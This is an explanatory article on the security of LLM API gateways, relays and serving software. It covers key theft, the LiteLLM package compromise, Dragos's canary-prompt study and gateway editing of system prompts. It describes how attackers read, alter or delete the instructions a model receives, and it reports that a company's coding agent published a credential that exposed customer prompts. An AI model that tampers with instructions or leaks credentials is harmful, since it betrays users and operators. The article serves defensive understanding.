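# What attackers gain by compromising the parts of a language model API that handle only text

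## The parts of a model API that never hold the weights

Most people who use a large language model send text through an application programming interface (API) to a company that runs the model, and the company's servers send text back. The model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer, so developers have good reason to guard the machines that load the weights.

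The servers and accelerator chips that load the weights and compute the answers make up the weight-holding tier. They do only part of the work. Before a request reaches them, it passes through software that checks who sent it, counts how much the customer has used, adds instructions, picks a server and manages the queue. The answer comes back through much of the same software. This software doesn't need the weights, and it makes up the token-only tier, which handles requests and answers as text or as tokens, the numbered word fragments that text is split into so a model can process it.

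An attacker who takes over part of the token-only tier cannot copy the model from it, because that tier doesn't hold the weights. The attacker may still be able to read or change what customers write and what the model answers, redirect requests to a different model, or lift the limits on an account. What the attacker can do depends on the data that the compromised component handles.

Real systems divide the work this way. vLLM is an open-source program for serving models. Its *Architecture Overview* describes an API server process that handles web requests and turns text into tokens, an engine core process that schedules the work, and one worker process per graphics processor (GPU). Only the workers load weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a similar division for the company's Claude models, in which an API Server turns the prompt into tokens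 and runs most of the logic behind a request, and only a separate Inference Server receives the weights. Both servers work on the customer's text unencrypted.

### From request to answer

In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the example of a coding agent, a program that lets a model work on a programmer's files and run commands there. The agent asks a model to fix a failing software build. It sends the request over a connection encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects ordinary web browsing, so nobody listening on the network can read it. TLS protects the text only as far as the gateway, the entry service where the client's encrypted connection ends. The gateway checks the client's key and passes the request on.

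The gateway has to decrypt each request to read the customer's API key, which is in the header, and the name of the model, which is often in the body. TLS encrypts header and body together, so the client can't give the gateway the key without also giving it the prompt. Google Cloud's *Configure Body-Based Routing* describes an extension to the company's gateway that receives the whole request, including the prompt, just to copy the model's name from the body into a header, where routing rules can match it.

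The gateway then opens a second connection to the next machine. Even if both connections are secure, the gateway holds the whole exchange in memory as plain text. Xie and colleagues point out that, for services that forward requests to outside model providers, this includes the prompt, the response and every tool input and output, and that the agent cannot tell from outside whether it got the provider's exact response. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity checks between the client and the model that would expose a change made on the way. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes an alternative in which the client encrypts its text for a hardware-isolated enclave next to the model, so that everything in between forwards text it cannot read.

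Once the gateway has the key, it looks up the customer's account. A rate limiter then compares the account's recent use with its allowance and refuses or delays requests over the limit. The lookup needs only the key, and the limiter needs only an account identifier and usage figures, so an operator who runs them as separate services can keep the text away from both. If they run as modules inside the gateway process, they share its memory, and an attacker who controls either module can read whatever the gateway reads.

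The API then assembles the text that the model will process, which is seldom the user's words alone. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's text, for example to fix the model's role or forbid certain subjects. Code joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of available tools into one text, using a layout called a chat template, and a tokeniser converts the result into numbers called tokens. In NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow*, which documents another serving framework, the front end does this before it sends the request to a worker. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing API answers, also lists "middleware that injects defaults or policy text" among the components that a request may cross. Code that does this work must be able to read the conversation and write to it. The model receives one sequence of tokens,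 with no separate record of what the operator meant to include.

The router then decides which model version or server answers. Some routing decisions need no text. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) explains that vLLM's API server gives each engine a score of four times its waiting requests plus its running ones, and picks the engine with the lowest score. Other routers use the prompt to save computing time. A server keeps intermediate results for text it has recently processed, and can reuse them if a new prompt begins with the same words. *Lodestar* (Lim, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that exploits this by tokenising each incoming prompt and comparing it with an index of what every server has cached.

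The request joins a queue at the chosen server. GPUs work most efficiently on many requests at once, so a batch scheduler decides at every step which requests go into the next batch. vLLM's scheduler takes requests in order of arrival or by priority, within a token budget for each step. It could make this decision using only token counts, priorities and free memory, but its process also holds the tokens themselves and computes a fingerprint of each block of 16 tokens to find reusable results. Anyone with the tokeniser's vocabulary can turn those tokens back into text.

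The weights are first used when the GPU workers compute the answer, one or a few tokens at a time. The serving software turns these tokens back into text, and the API server streams the text to the client as it arrives. An answer can also contain a tool call, a structured instruction that an agent program carries out, such as a shell command. *Flama* (2026) presents a serving framework in which a decoder picks tool calls out of the generated text and passes them on as separate events. In the coding example, the tool call is a command to install a software package on the programmer's machine. The token-only tier also attaches the usage figures and, in many APIs, the name of the model that supposedly answered. A dishonest gateway controls what the client sees in these fields, so the client cannot rely on them to detect the dishonesty.

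### Two meanings of "router"

The literature uses "routing" for two different jobs. In the paper by Xie and colleagues, it means brokering requests to accounts with model providers. The broker picks an account from a pool it keeps, attaches that account's provider key, forwards the request and records the tokens used. A provider key is the secret credential a gateway uses to call a model provider, and anyone who holds it can send requests at the account owner's expense. *CEMA-Router* (2026) covers model routing, which it defines as deciding, before execution begins, which model or provider should process a request. For instance, a router might send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model.

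An attacker gains different things by compromising the account broker and the model-choosing component. The account broker holds keys that an attacker can keep using after losing access to the machine, until somebody revokes them. The model-choosing component may hold no provider keys, but whoever controls it decides which model or server answers the customer. Many commercial services do both jobs. It is clearest to call a third-party service that forwards requests under its own accounts a "relay", and to keep "router" for the component that picks the model or server.

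### What each component can do

The table below follows from the data each component handles in designs like those above, assuming the attacker controls only that component.

| Component | Read | Alter the request | Alter the answer | Choose the model | Count and order requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway or relay that ends the encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing the model name or destination | Yes |
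| Key check as a separate service | Credentials only | No | No | No | Can admit or refuse |
| Rate limiter as a separate service | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| System prompt assembly | Prompts | Yes | Only indirectly, through the instructions | No | No |
| Router that reads the request | Prompts | Only if it forwards the request itself | Only if answers return through it | Yes | Partly, by choosing the queue |
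| Scheduler that holds tokens (vLLM's engine core) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scheduler that receives only token counts | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Output decoding and streaming | Answers | No | Yes | No | Can delay answers and misreport usage |
| Logging service that receives copies | Yes | No | No | No | Can count |

The two scheduler rows differ because of an engineering choice. Xie and colleagues built a relay in which an enclave handles the text, while the operator's ordinary machine still does the authentication, account selection and billing. An attacker who compromises the ordinary machine gains little. For the coding request in their example, the attacker could see that the exchange used 1,240 tokens, along with lengths, timings, the account and whether the request succeeded. These details can reveal something about the content. The attacker could also make a request fail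 or cut an answer short, but could not read the text or pass off an altered answer as genuine.

A scheduler that works from counts alone would be in a similar position. But reusing cached results saves time and money, and finding them requires comparing prompts. So some components that could otherwise work without the text handle it for efficiency, and a name such as "scheduler" is a poor guide to what an attacker would get.

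### Who runs the gateway, and who attacks it

Software of this kind runs in three settings. A model developer runs its own front end, which carries the traffic of all its direct customers. A company may host a gateway that gives its staff and programs one address for several model providers. The gateway holds the company's provider keys and carries only the company's traffic. A relay does the same job for strangers, often at a lower price or in places where the provider does not sell. The software is easy to get. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 25,400 stars and 1.25 million pulls for *New API*, an open-source template for such services.

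The attackers differ too:

- An outside intruder gets in through a software flaw or a stolen password, and has to stay hidden from the operator.
- An insider or a dishonest operator needs no break-in and may control the logs as well.
- A poisoned software dependency is a library into which somebody has slipped malicious code. It runs with the gateway's own rights wherever an honest operator installs it, as happened with LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, in March 2026.

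Public measurements mostly cover one combination of these, the relay with a dishonest operator. Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a non-random sample of 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Such tests, run from the customer's side, can catch a changed answer or a bait credential that somebody later uses. But a relay that quietly stores conversations while returning correct answers would pass the response checks that Wu and colleagues ran. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looks at companies that host models and might swap in a cheaper one, so the suspect is again the operator.

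Much less is public about a large developer's own front end. The best evidence is an accident described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company reports that from 5 August 2025 a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. Routing alone can therefore degrade answers at a major developer for weeks before engineers find the cause, without any change to the weights. The postmortem doesn't show whether an intruder could do the same on purpose, since an intruder would also have to get past access controls and change reviews that the internal mistake did not.

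The attacks described in the relay studies could also happen at a developer's gateway, because any gateway that decrypts requests can read and change them, whoever owns it. But the share of relays that misbehave reflects who goes into that business and why, so it is not a good estimate of the chance that a developer's gateway is compromised.

### Where the boundary blurs

The table assumes that the attacker stays inside one component, which may not hold in real deployments. Credentials are probably the most serious way for an attacker to move between tiers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic work through a case in which a model's owner keeps the encrypted weights in Amazon's cloud storage and the decryption key in Amazon's key management service. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can find the files and the key, then grant themselves permission to decrypt with a simple policy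 edit, without touching a GPU server. If a gateway's machine stores cloud credentials with rights like these, an attacker who breaks into the gateway can also reach the weights.

Shared machines are another weak point. In vLLM's documentation, a typical installation on one computer with four GPUs runs six processes: an API server, an engine core and four workers. The weights stay out of the API server's process, but they are on the same machine, so an intruder who uses that process to gain administrator rights on the operating system can reach them. Gordic's larger example uses two computers, but one still runs the API server beside engines that hold weights. That server can send the engines control commands as well as customers' requests. To limit an attacker who compromises a gateway to the gains listed in its row of the table, the operator has to put the gateway on separate machines, give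 it credentials that administer nothing else, and restrict the commands that the engines accept from it.

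## Reading stored keys, prompts and answers

A gateway always holds provider keys, configuration files and logs that an intruder can copy. Customers' text passes through the gateway, and an intruder who wants to read it live needs access at that moment. Keys are usually the easiest to turn into money, and a gateway tends to hold many of them.

### Why a gateway holds so many keys

A service that only checks keys can store a hash of each key, which can't practically be turned back into the key, and compare it with the hash of each incoming key. A gateway that calls model providers on its users' behalf must send the real provider key with every request, so a hash isn't enough. Encrypting the keys on disk helps against someone who steals a backup. But the running program must decrypt the keys to use them, and an attacker who runs code inside that program can do the same.

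Companies often install a gateway to keep their provider keys in one place. Staff and programs receive keys that work only at the gateway, where an administrator can cap or cancel them, so the provider keys stay off laptops. LiteLLM is a gateway that offers one interface to more than 100 providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), which draws on work with Amitai Cohen at the cloud security company Wiz, puts LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments. One installation can hold a key for every provider a company uses and may also connect to the company's internal tools.

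A thief can run requests on a stolen provider key, which security researchers call LLMjacking, or sell access to it, for example through a relay. If the relay uses a stolen key from its pool, the customer pays the relay and the provider bills the victim. The customer may well get a genuine answer from the right model and have no reason to suspect theft. A low price doesn't prove that a relay uses stolen keys, since bulk discounts or a cheaper model sold under the advertised name would also explain it.

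Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell model access through their general cloud accounts, so a loosely restricted credential may also let a thief read stored files, look up other passwords or create new users. A thief with those rights can make new credentials that keep working after the owner cancels the stolen one.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively attributes the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically during its builds. The project's team believes that credentials stolen in that compromise gave the attackers access to LiteLLM's publishing pipeline, and that they may have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. The attackers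 then bypassed the normal release process and uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malicious code.

Both versions contained malicious code in the file that runs the gateway's server. Version 1.82.8 also included a type of file that Python processes every time it starts, so the malicious code could run even if nobody started the gateway.

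The malware appears to have searched the host for environment variables, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to servers), credentials for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and tokens for Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web domain that contained LiteLLM's name but didn't belong to the project. Many operators supply provider keys to a gateway as environment variables, so on a typical installation the search would have found those too.

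LiteLLM reported that the packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but in the same notice it warned everyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM from PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day, a window of more than five hours. It didn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that many companies keep their own copies of public packages, which can remain available after PyPI has withdrawn the originals.

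The number of victims is harder to determine, and LiteLLM's notice doesn't estimate it. Download counts wouldn't reveal it, because automated build systems can install the same package many times, while a single installation on a shared gateway may expose a whole company's keys. The risk depended heavily on how people installed LiteLLM. The official Docker image, a ready-made bundle that fixes the exact version of everything inside it, never included the bad packages, and neither did the project's hosted service. People who requested the newest version on the morning the bad packages were available were at risk, as were people who installed another AI tool that installed LiteLLM without their noticing.

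By this account, the malware collected secrets stored on host machines. LiteLLM doesn't report that the malware also copied the prompts and answers passing through the gateway. Code in the gateway's server file could have copied them, since that file handles the traffic in plain text, so the attackers seem to have preferred the keys. Keys are small, and a program can find and send them in a single run. To copy the traffic, the attackers would have needed to stay in the system and move far more data without anyone noticing.

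The team told affected users to replace every credential on the machine, hired Google's Mandiant unit to help with the investigation, and released a clean version on 30 March. Replacing the credentials stops a thief from using the old ones, but it doesn't remove any accounts the thief has already created with them.

### Gateways with default keys or none

Attackers can get into some gateways without poisoning a package, because the owners never changed the default settings. Shriki and Cohen scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. About 295, or 9.6%, accepted the default master key or asked for no key at all. If the owner had not set up authentication, the software gave every visitor administrator access.

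The two researchers wanted to know whether an intruder could do worse than run up a bill. With the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they searched LiteLLM's source code for ways to take over the machine, and found several weaknesses:

- The part of the gateway that connects models to outside tools had its own login check, which let in callers with invalid credentials. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways. What a caller could then do depended on the tools, which might include a database or a code repository.
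- An administrator could run code on the host with full privileges. On a gateway with the default key, any outsider could act as administrator, and so could take over the machine.
- An administrator could use a forwarding feature to obtain credentials for the surrounding cloud account.

LiteLLM has patched the login and code-running flaws. It left the forwarding feature unchanged because the feature doesn't count as a vulnerability when only a legitimate administrator can use it.

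Attackers have already used the login flaw. Wiz saw attempts to exploit it on its honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers exploit in practice. Honeypot data doesn't show how many real gateways were compromised. The 9.6% figure covers only gateways exposed to the public internet, not those on internal networks, and some of the exposed ones may be abandoned trials with no working keys.

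A large developer's own front end has fewer usable stored keys to steal. It serves the developer's own models, so it doesn't need other companies' provider keys, and it can store its customers' keys as hashes. An intruder who controls the running front end would still see each customer's usable key when a request arrives, along with the prompts and answers.

### What an agent's request contains

The owner of a stolen key can cancel it but cannot take back stolen text, and a request from an agent program contains a great deal of text.

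Most model APIs can handle each call independently, and an agent that uses them this way resends the whole conversation with every request. When the coding agent from the earlier example tries to repair the failing build, its first request contains the system prompt, descriptions of its tools and the programmer's question. The model outputs a command to read the build log, and the agent runs it and adds the result to the next request. The agent then adds a configuration file in the same way. If that file contains a database password, the agent sends the password to the provider in the next request and every later one until the session ends or the agent trims its history. An attacker who intercepts only the twentieth request therefore gets most of what the previous nineteen contained.

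A prompt may contain secrets that the programmer never typed. For example, a coding agent may include a password because it is in a file that the model needs. Answers can also contain sensitive material, such as rewritten source code, document summaries, and tool calls with their arguments. A rival could use captured answers to train its own model.

### Two million baited prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports the largest public test of who reads such text. HD Moore is the chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos and the creator of Metasploit, a well-known toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. From July to November, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained canaries, which are unique fake secrets whose use proves that someone read the text around them.

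According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the canaries were access keys for an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, SSH passwords, unique web links and references to private code repositories. The team sent each secret only once, in one prompt to one provider. It controlled the systems where anyone would try to use a secret, so it could match every attempt to the prompt that had contained it. Liu and colleagues had also planted credentials in their tests of relays, but on a much smaller scale.

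At least three hosting companies had intruders and didn't know until Dragos contacted them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the fullest account of the largest one. In a few short windows in late October, somebody took every bait request that the team sent to one provider, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys. Real customers' requests went through the same systems at the same time. Dragos is almost certain that the thief copied those too, but the bait requests can't prove it.

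In some cases, the thief began testing keys within hours. The thief's next steps matched the uses of a stolen cloud credential described above. The thief listed storage folders, searched the two Amazon services where customers keep passwords and settings, tried to create keys for Bedrock (Amazon's service for calling language models), and tried to add user accounts that would have preserved access. In total, the thief made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems, all against empty accounts.

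One attacker seems to have had access to two of the three providers at the same time, since a single rented server used secrets from both. On 1 November the same attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing tool, but only to check that keys they already had still worked.

### Resellers and hidden hops

Some of the leaks happened on an inference marketplace, without a break-in. People with access to a model offer it for sale there, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found that some sellers offered the lowest prices and logged the requests they received. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand, then tested several of the planted AWS keys from the same computer.

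The team had sent one of those keys to a different routing service, which was passing some of its traffic to the marketplace. A customer couldn't have known that the key would end up there. The service has since told Dragos that it stopped. When the team traced about 2,000 request paths, it found several hundred systems that it couldn't identify. So a customer who has carefully checked one company's privacy policy may be sending text to another company, or to a computer in a stranger's home.

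A Chinese AI lab accounted for much of the remaining activity. Between July and October, its systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the baited prompts that the team sent to its models. Prompts sent through American hosting companies that resell the lab's models triggered the same visits, so at least part of the text was flowing back to the lab. Moore's post doesn't name the lab. According to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Dragos identified the Chinese developer MiniMax as the company whose cloud systems had exposed users' data, even when they had opted out of storage.

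*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises MiniMax's explanation. According to the company, a security monitoring system extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax says it has deleted the stored links and switched off this processing on the forwarding paths it has confirmed. Apart from those visits, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had gone to outsiders.

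MiniMax's explanation is plausible for the automatic visits, because security products often open links to check for malware. The Korean news report *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) mentions test links that were opened 40 to 130 hours after the request, and a security log that held the links would explain the delay. But MiniMax also concedes that a program that played no part in answering the request read the prompts, and that a log kept pieces of them, although some of the customers had asked for no storage at all.

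In another episode, someone posted a prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the team had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters. The company concluded, The Hacker News reports, that whoever posted the rest was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. However, a log containing only the links would have been enough. Someone had therefore kept the link, but it is unclear how much of the prompt they had kept with it.

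### OpenRouter's response

Many of these requests can reach a host through OpenRouter, a large relay that connects users to third-party hosting companies through one interface. OpenRouter responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. Some providers have Zero Data Retention status, which means they promise not to store prompts and answers after processing them. OpenRouter also withdrew this status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider. Some of these endpoints belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, but others lost the status as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations.

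OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continually. It is also checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding and asking for evidence before it restores an endpoint's status. By 1 December it had not named the three providers it had removed. These may not be the three in which Dragos found intruders, because OpenRouter's announcement also covers providers that showed signs of breaking their own data policies.

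### What a canary can prove

An AWS key is too long and random to guess. If someone uses a key that appeared in only one prompt, that is some of the strongest evidence available in this field that a person or program read the prompt or a copy of it.

A visit to a link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the use of a key, because a security scanner, search tool or preview feature may open a link with no human involved and no bad intent. Dragos recorded a large American provider still visiting one link more than two months after a single request to its search service. A customer can conclude from this that the link was kept after the request, but not that someone stole it. It is hard to find an innocent explanation for someone logging in with a password found in another person's prompt.

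Moore's data also miss intruders who copy prompts only to study a company's plans, or who recognise the bait and don't use it. The three breaches are therefore a minimum for the services the team tested. They don't give a rate for the industry, because the team chose which services to test and how many prompts to send to each.

A canary identifies the company that received the prompt, but usually not the machine or program there that leaked it. The marketplace case shows that even the company responsible for the leak can be uncertain, because the recipient may have passed the text to someone else. The breached hosts run models as well as gateways, so an intruder who stole prompts from one of them might have been in the entry service, a log store or a GPU server with the weights loaded.

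The late October theft left a better clue about where the thief had access. Some of the stolen requests were ones the provider had rejected before any model ran, so they never reached the scheduler or the GPUs. Dragos concluded that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived. This looks like a compromised gateway, or something directly in front of or behind one, and it is the closest thing in the study to an observed theft from the token-only tier. It still doesn't show that the thief was confined to that tier, since the thief may have had access elsewhere and copied traffic there because it was most convenient.

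Many of these hosting companies serve models whose weights anyone can download. An intruder there gains little by copying the weights, even if they can reach them, so the customers' text is more valuable to them. An intruder's priorities could differ at a developer that keeps its weights secret.

An intruder can read text without touching a gateway. *Security Incident Report* (2026), from NEAR AI, another company that runs models for customers, describes an attacker who used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, to execute code on an inference server. On 8 November the attacker could have watched users' requests as that server processed them. The server was in the tier that holds the model's weights, but the result for customers was much the same as if the attacker had compromised the front end. The company also found that its logs had exposed two customers' API keys,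 which it revoked.

### Stored copies and live traffic

An attacker can obtain prompts by intercepting them as they pass through the system or by taking stored copies. To intercept them, the attacker must keep code running at a point where the text is unencrypted and continuously send data out without being noticed, and this captures only the text that arrives during that time. Taking stored copies may require only a password to the right storage folder, and one download can contain months of other people's work.

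Together AI, a large hosting company, suffered the second kind of theft. In *Security event* (2026), it told customers that some prompts from June and July had leaked. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), the company had collected samples of customers' requests to three models for software testing, mostly on four days in those months, and kept them in a private online repository. Later, an AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects published a credential that opened the repository. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. Because the prompts had been copied out of the serving system months earlier, the outsider could get them without breaking into a gateway or a GPU server.

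Sometimes the stored copies have no access controls. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that 302.ai, a service that gives access to many AI models, left 17.6 million files open in cloud storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs. The researchers who found the files did not confirm that anyone malicious had accessed them. Data can also leak from a company that the customer doesn't deal with directly. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an incident at the hosting company Fireworks AI that exposed some users' AI conversations in Notion, a note-taking app.

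Many providers offer a batch service, in which a customer uploads a file with thousands of prompts and collects the answers hours later at a lower price. The provider has to store the prompts until it has processed them and the answers until the customer fetches them. An intruder with access to that storage could copy a complete dataset at once. Uploaded files can also remain in storage much longer than a batch job needs. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that passes some requests on to other model providers, tells customers that files sent through its file service stay on the provider's systems until someone deletes them, so the service doesn't qualify for Zero Data Retention.

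Large developers have had leaks of stored text too. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in an open-source library for its cache had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. No attacker was involved, and the affected component never handled weights, but the case shows that the text-handling parts of a major developer's service can mix up customers' data without any failure in the model. This is a different problem from the timing differences that sometimes let an outsider infer what a cache holds.

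### What Zero Data Retention can limit

Retention settings govern how long a provider keeps text after answering. Whatever the settings, the text has to be in memory while the provider works on it, because the server must read a prompt before the model can answer it. Suppose a customer sends about the same amount of text every day, the provider keeps it for R days, and an intruder who can read both the stored copies and the live traffic stays for T days. The intruder gets up to R + T days of the customer's text. If the provider stores nothing, R is zero and the intruder still gets T days.

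With a retention period of 30 days, an intruder who has access for one day could take 31 days of text, and Zero Data Retention would cut that to one day. An intruder who stays for 120 days could take 150 days of text, which the setting would cut only to 120. The setting therefore helps a lot against a short intrusion but much less against the months-long ones that Dragos found. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Some of the requests stolen from the breached hosts did carry the Zero Data Retention flag.

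The sum also assumes that the provider keeps its promise, which customers mostly can't check. In the Chinese lab's case, about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention had their links fetched anyway. The cause may have been a deliberate policy or, as in MiniMax's account, a security system that nobody had connected to the privacy setting. Logs, test samples and crash reports can hold prompts, and an engineer who adds one may not know that some customers have paid not to have their prompts stored.

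This gets worse when requests pass through several companies. OpenRouter describes its Zero Data Retention option as a routing filter that sends requests only to providers that do not store data. The filter relies on what OpenRouter knows about each provider, so it does not cover any undisclosed company to which a provider forwards the request. The more familiar option, refusing to let providers train on one's data, is weaker still. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* points out that this option excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them.

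Customers can limit what an attacker gains by reading their stored prompts and answers. Atlas Cloud, a company that resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of them to treat every secret in their prompts as exposed, to search their prompts and answers for keys, passwords and private links, and to revoke what they found. It takes less work to keep such secrets away from the agent, or to give it credentials that expire within hours and allow access only to what the task needs. Customers can also place their own canary among the files that an agent reads, which takes very little work and may give a warning that the provider can't.

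Dragos also advises sending sensitive material directly to the service provider, which it calls the smallest exposure available. This avoids the hidden relays and the sellers on home connections, but the provider's own gateway still reads everything. The Dragos findings don't include a confirmed break-in at the front end of a large developer with secret weights. However, the method catches only thieves who use what they steal, so it could have missed an intruder there who hadn't yet done so.

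## Removing or changing the instructions a model receives

An attacker who can read a request at the gateway can usually also change it before passing it on. One simple change is to delete the system prompt.

A typical request names the model and has four other parts: the system prompt, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. They reach the gateway as labelled fields in one block of text. Each message also has a role, usually "system", "user" or "assistant", showing who is supposed to have written it. Software that can edit the block can delete, add or rewrite any of these fields, including the roles.

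Companies have good reasons to edit requests in this way, and gateway makers offer it as a feature. Kong's *AI Prompt Decorator* describes an add-on that inserts messages at the start or end of a conversation, and calls the change "completely transparent", meaning that the program that sent the request doesn't notice it. In an example from API7, another gateway company with a similar add-on, a client sends messages A and B, the operator has set up an opening message P1 and a closing message X1, and the model provider receives P1, A, B, X1. Apache APISIX's *ai-prompt-decorator* documents an open-source version that lets the operator give an added message any of the three roles. These add-ons only insert text, but an attacker who controls the gateway's code can also remove and rewrite text.

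*System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) lists interception between the developer and the model as one way to alter a system prompt. An eavesdropper on the network would have to break the encryption to do that, but an attacker inside the gateway wouldn't.

Suppose that an online furniture shop uses a model to answer customers, and an attacker deletes the system prompt on the way.

| Part of the request | As the shop sends it | As the model receives it |
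|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Answer questions about orders from our shop. Staff must approve refunds above £50, so never promise one. | Nothing |
| Conversation | A customer writes that a £180 table arrived scratched and asks for the money back. | The same |
| Tool description | Look up an order by its number. | The same |
| Settings | At most 200 words | The same |

With the system prompt in place, the model would probably apologise, ask for the order number and explain that a member of staff has to approve the refund. Without it, the model would probably still be polite and might look up the order. But the request would no longer include the £50 limit, so the model might tell the customer that the shop will return the money. It might also help with homework or write a poem, because the rule limiting it to customers' orders would be missing too.

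The attacker could instead just change £50 to £500. The answers would keep the shop's usual tone and subject, and only the refund decisions would change.

### Why the change is hard to notice

The model receives the whole request as a single sequence of tokens. Special markers separate the system prompt from the user's text, but they only record the roles that the software assigned, not who wrote the words. A forged system prompt produces the same tokens as a genuine one with the same wording, so the model can't tell them apart. A missing system prompt isn't suspicious either, because many legitimate API requests don't have one.

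Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, so that a customer can't simply tell the shop's assistant to ignore its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of such attempts in the company's tests. This training also helps an attacker who writes the system prompt, because the model is more likely to follow it even when the user objects.

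The shop's software receives an answer and some usage figures. Models often vary their wording and sometimes make mistakes, so one unwise promise of a refund doesn't suggest tampering. If the attacker removes a long system prompt, the number of input tokens should fall, and a careful client could compare the reported number with its own count. However, the attacker can change the reported number too.

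The shop could also add a harmless rule to its system prompt, such as ending every answer with the shop's telephone number, and check that the number appears. This would probably reveal the deletion of the whole prompt, but not a change from £50 to £500. The shop's customers are even less able to detect tampering, since they have never seen the prompt. Only cryptographic proof could establish that the request arrived unchanged.

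### What system prompts contain

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of them leaked or reconstructed. A simple word-matching program sorted the text by purpose. It assigned about 58% of the words to tools and technical procedures, 12% to formatting and style, and 5% to safety policy. In prompts for coding agents and other autonomous agents, tools and procedures took up more than 80%. Among the most sternly worded lines, with words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 concerned the use of tools and 56 concerned harmful content.

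An attacker who deletes a whole system prompt is likely to break the product. A coding agent that has lost its instructions for editing files would soon fail, and its users would complain. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has more reason to change only a few lines.

These percentages are rough. When the researchers checked 48 passages, the program had put 73% of them in the right category. A longer prompt can also contain more safety policy even if the policy makes up a smaller share of it. For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues compared the system prompt that Anthropic publishes with a longer leaked one. On average, safety policy made up 34.5% of the published prompts and 8.9% of the leaked ones. But the leaked prompts averaged 20,215 words and the published ones 3,080, so the leaked prompts contained more safety policy, roughly 1,800 words compared with about 1,100.

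### How much the wording changes a model's behaviour

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) kept the users' requests fixed and changed only the system prompt. They wrote 72 prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, and tested them on 13 models.

A model can refuse more unsafe requests because it separates them better from safe ones, or because it refuses more of everything. To distinguish the two, the researchers used a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

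d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

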